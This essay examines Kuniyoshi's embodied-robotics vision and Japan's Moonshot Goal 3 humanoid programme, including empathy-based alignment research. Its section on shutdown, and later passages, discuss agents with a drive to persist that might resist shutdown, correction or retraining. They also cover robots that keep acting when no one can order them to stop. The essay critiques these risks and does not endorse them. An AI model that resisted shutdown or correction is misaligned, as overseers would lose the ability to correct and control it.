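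Some of this research draws on Kuniyoshi's. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a paper he co-wrote. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) cites a 2009 survey of developmental robotics that he wrote with Minoru Asada and others, and *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) cites his group's research on homeostasis. These citations are to his robotics research and are not endorsements of super-embodiment.

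Other researchers make similar arguments. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) starts from Damasio's account of feeling and argues that a robot can have authentic empathy only if the process that creates it mirrors the human one, which is close to Kuniyoshi's case for development. In *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) argue that shared embodied cognition is the crucial step towards robots and people understanding each other. These three and Kuniyoshi may have influenced each other, since he cited their earlier work in his 2019 review.

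### Would it let people switch it off?

Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities.

The objection is harder to answer than this suggests, because under their own definitions permanent shutdown is a terminal state with zero empowerment, which their agent learns to avoid. They also hope that experience of irreversible events will make the agent cautious about drastic actions, but few events are more irreversible for the agent than its own permanent shutdown, and survival could be one of the priorities it shares with us.

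Making shutdown resemble sleep would be a partial solution. An agent that expected to wake up again would have less reason to resist, and could still be vulnerable to being crushed or burned. This might work for routine maintenance, but it wouldn't help when people wanted to scrap the machine or retrain it to have different goals.

Kuniyoshi faces the same difficulty, because super-embodiment includes metabolism. His University of Tokyo laboratory's publication list, *Refereed Journal Articles*, includes a 2024 paper on homeostasis that he wrote with Naoto Yoshida, Tatsuya Daikoku and Yukie Nagai. In the 2019 review, Kuniyoshi also singled out WAMOEBA as one of the few projects to address the deep structure of emotion. WAMOEBA derived a robot's emotions from a self-preservation function involving battery level and heat. He objected that it didn't model continuous development in a detailed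 human body. He did not discuss what such a robot would do if someone tried to switch it off.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct takes the opposite approach. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. People do not generally accept shutdown, so a faithful artificial humanity would break the code. But human control requires someone able to exercise it, and the passenger who has fainted in the self-driving car cannot do so.

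### Empathy and principles without a body

Several proposals aim for something like care without the organs. In August 2025, the month of the keynote, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for AI with "maternal instincts". *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) also starts from mothers, tracing human morality to a bond with offspring that gradually extended to mates, kin and groups. Like Kuniyoshi, it harshly criticizes RLHF, but it proposes self-awareness and empathy as the machine's own motives. One clear attraction of the maternal model is that a mother looks after someone much weaker who can do little for her in return, the case where the argument from empowerment was weakest.

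Wyrick looked for the beginnings of empathy in small neural networks, in the form of activity resembling that of mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Wyrick trained networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad, in which losing energy represented distress, and compared their internal activity when they were in distress with their activity when the other player was. Shared patterns appeared when each player's outcome depended on the other's and the network was a suitable size. According to Wyrick, a network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately, whereas a smaller one has to reuse what it has learned about itself.

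The networks had no bodies, so overlapping representations of self and other evidently don't require a body. It is less clear what this shows about morality. Wyrick used supervised learning, in which the training examples supply the right answers, so the networks did not have to discover that helping was worthwhile. Wyrick also notes that empathy can produce favouritism, and that someone overwhelmed by another person's pain may try to escape it.

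Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, disagree with Kuniyoshi more directly. They want to model machine empathy on the human brain. In their example, an AI averts a 60 per cent risk of human extinction by releasing a virus that sterilises half of humanity. They think most people would reject this by imagining its effect on themselves and their families, without consulting any theory. Kuniyoshi could agree with that, but Gonier and colleagues regard automatic processes such as imitating movement as useful for robotics and unlikely to matter much for moral decisions. In Kuniyoshi's developmental scenario, understanding other people grows out of those same processes.

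Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles instead of empathy. A model criticises and revises its own responses according to a list of principles, and further training then rewards responses that follow them. Kuniyoshi would presumably call this superficial for the same reason he calls RLHF superficial. One advantage he doesn't discuss is that people can read, debate and change a list of principles, which they can't do with a value that emerged from a simulated childhood.

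### Beauty and the upper abdomen

One of those principles appears in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi. They asked whether language models respond to beauty as people do, using answers from 511 Japanese-speaking participants, each of whom had looked at 18 photographs from a set of 347. The participants rated each photograph's beauty, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something.

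The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models, comparable questions. The models gave a number for each of seven body parts instead of clicking. For both groups, the team then calculated how closely the photographs' ranking by beauty matched their ranking by sensation in each body part.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty went with | more sensation in the upper abdomen | less sensation in the hands and feet, in many conditions |
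| Arousal went with | more sensation in the lower abdomen | more sensation in many parts of the body |
| Emotions linked to beauty | joy, admiration, satisfaction | mostly the same, plus awe and entrancement |

Abe and colleagues suggest that knowledge of inner sensations is hard to pick up from text. Other people can't observe what someone feels in the stomach, and people differ in how well they notice such feelings and put them into words. This explanation is sensible, but the different ways in which viewers and models answered may account for some of the gap. The models also reported the body parts they associated with a picture, and might have done better if asked to predict where Japanese viewers would click.

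The beauty ratings are less helpful to Kuniyoshi. The models' average ratings closely followed the human averages, but were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. The models' average was generally closer to an individual viewer's rating than another viewer's rating was. The three models, which have no bodies, largely agreed with people about what is beautiful but disagreed about where in the body one feels it. For alignment, the agreement about what is beautiful seems to matter more. Kuniyoshi could answer that agreement on everyday photographs is little evidence about unfamiliar cases, where he expects trained systems to fail, but the study didn't test any.

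Abe and colleagues also suspect that alignment training widened the gap. One of the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 is to choose the response "least likely to imply that you have a body", and another discourages responses that imply feelings or a human identity. A model trained this way might well give odd answers about its abdomen. But GPT-4o and Gemini also diverged from people, and Anthropic's principles can't explain that unless the developers of those models used similar training. Testing the same model before and after such training would show whether it widened the gap.

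In the paper, Abe and colleagues propose remedies ranging from robots that mimic the body's internal structure to connecting an AI to a human brain. Their first proposal is to attach sensors to many people and train AI on the recordings. If that worked, an AI could learn about inner sensation without having organs, and the case for building them would be weaker. They also ask how far anyone needs to align AI with people in this way, and suggest that systems with different values might sometimes benefit society more. That suggestion seems to conflict with the keynote, which presented artificial humanity as the goal.

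Daikoku, who studies music and the brain at the University of Tokyo, has since raised the more basic question of whether "bodily knowledge", a fashionable phrase in Japan, really exists. He asked this at a forum that the consultant Shuji Honjo described on his blog in September 2026, and warned that anyone who starts by assuming the body is important risks making a mystery of it. Daikoku instead tries to make people's bodily responses to music visible and work out what causes them.

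## The 2026 lecture on robots in Japanese society

On 13 November 2026, Kuniyoshi gave a lecture to a meeting of control engineers at the University of Tokyo about what he wants humanlike robots to do for Japan. The lecture was titled フィジカルAIを問い直す ("Rethinking physical AI"). Physical AI is AI that acts in the world through robots or other machines. Moriyama reported on the lecture for MONOist, a manufacturing news site, on 2 December.

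Kuniyoshi said he was speaking as a University of Tokyo professor, not as programme director of Moonshot Goal 3, and would draw on public documents. But the programme's documents contain much the same vision. His October 2025 slides for applicants already included the lecture's boldest idea, a "robot cloud".

### Moonshot Goal 3

In January 2020 Japan's government set the goal of having robots by 2050 that learn and act for themselves and live alongside people. The roboticist Toshio Fukuda directed the first phase, which ended in November 2025. Kuniyoshi took over that December for the second phase, which runs to 2030 and focuses on general-purpose humanoids.

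Kuniyoshi inherited good projects that were poorly coordinated. Outside reviewers gave five of the eight first-phase projects the top grade, but found that the teams had worked largely on their own and doubted that the director's central idea had reached them. Kuniyoshi reproduced this verdict in his slides for a government strategy meeting in July, *2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現* (2026), whose title is the goal's full name.

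The programme chose 14 projects from 53 applicants for its second phase. Three large projects can each receive up to 3 billion yen over five years, four narrower ones up to 1 billion, and seven exploratory ones up to 100 million over three years. The total is at most 13.7 billion yen, before any extensions.

Kuniyoshi wants all of them to work towards what he calls "True General-purpose Autonomy" in *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, his guidance for applicants. Today's humanoids, he writes, need retraining and adjustment whenever the task changes. He gives the example of a robot that helps someone dress, which is a version of the fainting passenger problem that a laboratory can test. The robot has to take clothes from a drawer, spread them out, undo the buttons, help the person into them and do the buttons up again. If a sleeve is inside out or the clothes aren't where they should be, the robot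 should still finish the job because it understands what dressing is for.

Under the policy, robots should also "empathize with human values and emotions". But the programme's main argument for the human shape is practical and doesn't depend on robots sharing human values. According to the education and science ministry's *研究開発構想案* (2025), a draft research plan for the goal, people designed tools, objects and rooms for human use, so a robot of human form can use them unaltered.

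### The woodworking shop

Well-being is one of the two watchwords of the programme's vision. Kuniyoshi said it means more than having robots replace people and raise productivity. He described a woodworking shop where skilled craftsmen refine their technique and make things that satisfy them. A humanoid robot joins the shop, helps the craftsmen, learns their skills and teaches newcomers, and people and robots then develop the craft together.

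One of the large projects, led by Kento Kawaharazuka at Kuniyoshi's centre, aims to build something like this. Its humanoid would learn by watching, listening and having its limbs guided, and would pass its skills on to other robots and people.

The example is appealing partly because the work itself is appealing. Craftsmen who love their trade have reasons to keep doing it, but someone who lifts patients on night shifts may not. Kuniyoshi also doesn't explain why the shop would still hire newcomers. A person needs years to learn joinery, whereas a second robot might need only a copy of what the first learned. Whether the newcomer gets the job would depend on the owner, the customers and perhaps the law. According to the programme's website, Kawaharazuka's project aims to produce a humanoid by 2050 that can do every physical job one could give to a part-time worker, and many people start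 out in those jobs.

The programme also lacks a clear measure of well-being. One of the original 2030 targets in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* was to develop robots that over 90 per cent of people would feel comfortable with. The revised 2030 targets drop that figure and require a prototype that could attract private investment.

### Two robots for every person

The other watchword is 融通無碍 (*yūzū muge*), roughly "adaptable without hindrance". Kuniyoshi connects it with Japan's ageing and shrinking population. Construction, manufacturing and farming are short of workers, and some firms with equipment and orders can't carry on for lack of staff. He said he believes using AI robots on a large scale is the only way to sustain society.

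Kuniyoshi envisions humanoids numbering more than twice the population. They would be everywhere, like infrastructure, and a robot cloud would reassign them as needs changed. A robot might harvest vegetables before dawn, patrol a hospital at night and go to a disaster area after an earthquake.

Japan has about 123 million people, so twice as many robots as people would mean about 246 million robots. Official projections put the population near 105 million by 2050, the programme's target year, which would still mean about 210 million robots.

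The labour shortage behind the proposal is real. Tanikawa (2024), in *労働力不足に対する、CPSを基盤としたIoT、AI、ロボットの活用*, slides from the national research institute AIST, puts Japan's working-age population at 87.26 million at its peak in 1995 and about 60 million by 2040. According to Kuniyoshi's July slides, the number of people working in farming fell by more than 55 per cent in 13 years. In November 2026, News On Japan's *Mujin Leads Push Into Physical AI* still described the country's labour shortages as chronic.

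These figures justify a large number of robots, but far fewer than 210 million. The working-age population will have fallen by about 27 million between 1995 and 2040. Kuniyoshi's fleet would be nearly eight times that number, and its machines could work around the clock. Some of the surplus might be spare capacity for emergencies, and an older population needs more care per head, but the labour shortage still doesn't justify two robots for each person.

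Robots on this scale are also unlikely to be the only solution. In a later presentation, Tanikawa (2025) proposes partly automating jobs, so that machines do the work of one person in two and the other person works with them. He also wants to let people do physical work remotely, so that those kept at home by age, disability or caring for relatives could take jobs. Moonshot Goal 1, a sister programme, takes a similar approach. ATR's *The Ishiguro Project* describes its "cybernetic avatars" as a response to the same ageing and labour shortage. More immigration would help too. Kuniyoshi doesn't reject remote operation, and his July slides suggest that people could control Goal 3's humanoids through Goal 1's system.

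### How far away the robots are

Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots reached nearly 18,000 in 2025, according to a Chinese report cited in Kuniyoshi's July slides. Of these, 6,624 were for entertainment, 1,962 for guide work and 1,656 for manufacturing. The survey in the slides found none made for care, homes, farming or construction. These uses include most of his top priorities for humanoids.

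If each robot lasts ten years, keeping 210 million in service would take 21 million new ones a year, more than a thousand times the world's output in 2025. To supply Japan alone, production would have to grow by about 33 per cent a year for 25 years. The world already makes more than four times as many motor vehicles, so that output isn't physically absurd, but few industries have grown so fast for so long.

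In the lecture, Kuniyoshi cited a forecast that the humanoid robot market will reach 8.7 trillion dollars in 2050, about three and a half times the size of today's car industry. His July slides show the market growing by 41.5 per cent a year, but this rate does not independently support the forecast because it is calculated from the size of the 2025 market and the 2050 forecast.

Japanese production is starting to pick up. In an enthusiastic blog post, *三菱自動車と提携したハイランダーズが日本のフィジカルAIを根底から変えるNVIDIA高速開発手法の詳細*, Imaizumi (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Motors and the startup Highlanders plan to build about 1,000 humanoids a month, partly for car factories. At that rate, they would make about 12,000 a year, two-thirds of the number shipped worldwide in 2025.

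Making the robots capable enough is harder than making enough of them. The programme's care robot, AIREC, earned a top grade in the first phase for performing varied movements with a high success rate after little training. By 2030 it is meant to be able to change an incontinence pad, which involves turning the patient, wiping the skin and managing clothing. The programme as a whole aims to have a prototype by then that completes at least two kinds of workplace task, with human support, when something is missing or out of place. These are sensible targets, but they leave twenty years to turn a supervised prototype into a machine that can do anything a person can. The working-age population will fall to about 60 million a decade before the robots are due.

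### A race that Japan can't win with data

Kuniyoshi said that the United States and China are far ahead in AI models, reinforcement learning and simulation, and that Japan has little chance if it competes with them on the same terms. He still wants Japan to develop its own base technology, because other countries might cut off access to theirs. He also wants it to build early strengths in embodiment, cognitive development and humanity.

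According to Kuniyoshi's July slides, American developers train robots on huge numbers of trials in simulation, while Chinese developers collect data by remotely operating many real, cheap robots. He calls both approaches "top-down" because they build general abilities in advance from large amounts of data. Goal 3 is meant to work "bottom-up", with robots that acquire abilities through trial, error and bodily experience where they work. Takahiro Nozaki of Keio University, whose project Kuniyoshi presented in the lecture, wants a robot to work out an object's hardness, friction and use from the forces it senses on contact.

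Touch is a good place to make this bet, because ordinary video doesn't record force. But a top-down robot might also learn on the spot. If a model trained on enormous amounts of data needs only a few examples to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, Japan loses its advantage. According to the slides, Chinese developers are also working on touch sensors and force control. Kuniyoshi's programme partly hedges against this risk. One of its projects, much like its foreign rivals, combines force control with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements.

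A table in the ministry's plan supports his choice of cognitive development, the study of how abilities grow through experience, as a Japanese strength. It rates activity in cognitive developmental robotics as notable and rising in Japan, notable but flat in Europe, and not notable in the United States, China or South Korea. So Japan leads partly because its main competitors do little work in the field. They may have overlooked something valuable or decided that other methods work better.

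Japanese industry is moving towards dependence on foreign base technology. *日立、富士通から三菱商事、三井物産までNVIDIAのフィジカルAIに大集結* (Imaizumi, 2026) lists 22 Japanese companies and organisations that said in July they would join a coalition around Cosmos, a set of models of the physical world made by the American chip company NVIDIA. They include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, and AIRoA, an AI robotics association that coordinates with Kuniyoshi's programme. The Cosmos models are open, so members could keep using copies they already had if relations worsened, but NVIDIA's chips and cloud computing would be harder to replace.

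### Safety, control and work

Kuniyoshi's programme includes work on preventing physical injury. Kenjiro Tadakuma of Osaka University is designing a robot hand and arm that are mechanically unlikely to exert dangerous force, even if the control software fails. This is the programme's most convincing use of embodiment as a safeguard, because the robot's body limits harm directly, without the robot needing any values. Another project measures when people find a passing robot frightening or in the way.

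In JST's *AI robots becoming partners that support life* (2022), Fukuda also discussed misuse, proposed regular inspections like those for cars and called for 99.9999 per cent safety. Even at that level of safety, with one risky action in a million going wrong, Kuniyoshi's fleet of 210 million robots would have 21,000 failures a day if each robot performed 100 such actions daily.

The programme gives less attention to social questions. Kuniyoshi's policy requires only the three large projects to address ethical, legal and social issues, although others may do so. JST's slides of March 2026 list six advisers to the programme, one of them from a faculty of humanities and sociology. A study group from the first phase has published a report on such issues.

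Research on values is also less secure than the lecture's emphasis on humanity suggests. AIREC is supposed to have emotions that arise from its own body, which is close to super-embodiment. But the July slides list separate work on AI that adapts to people's values and feelings among the things Kuniyoshi would like to add if he gets more money.

The same wish list includes robots that can make their own decisions when communications fail. They would be valuable after an earthquake, when the network is down, but they could also keep working when nobody could reach them with an order to stop. The shutdown problem would become even more serious if a robot's emotions gave it a reason to protect itself.

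A robot cloud also needs someone to decide where the robots go. In an earthquake, a city, a hospital and a factory owner might all want the same machines, and whoever controlled the system could withdraw labour from any of them. An intruder or a faulty update could affect millions of robots at once. In the July slides, Kuniyoshi describes the benefits of reassigning robots but doesn't say who would have the authority to do it, or how anyone would stop the whole fleet.

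They also do not discuss what happens to people's jobs and wages. Kuniyoshi's emphasis on the labor shortage is reasonable, because a robot that fills an empty post harms nobody while workers are scarce. But the robots he describes would far outnumber the unfilled jobs and be able to do whatever people can. Most people's income could then depend on who owned the robots.
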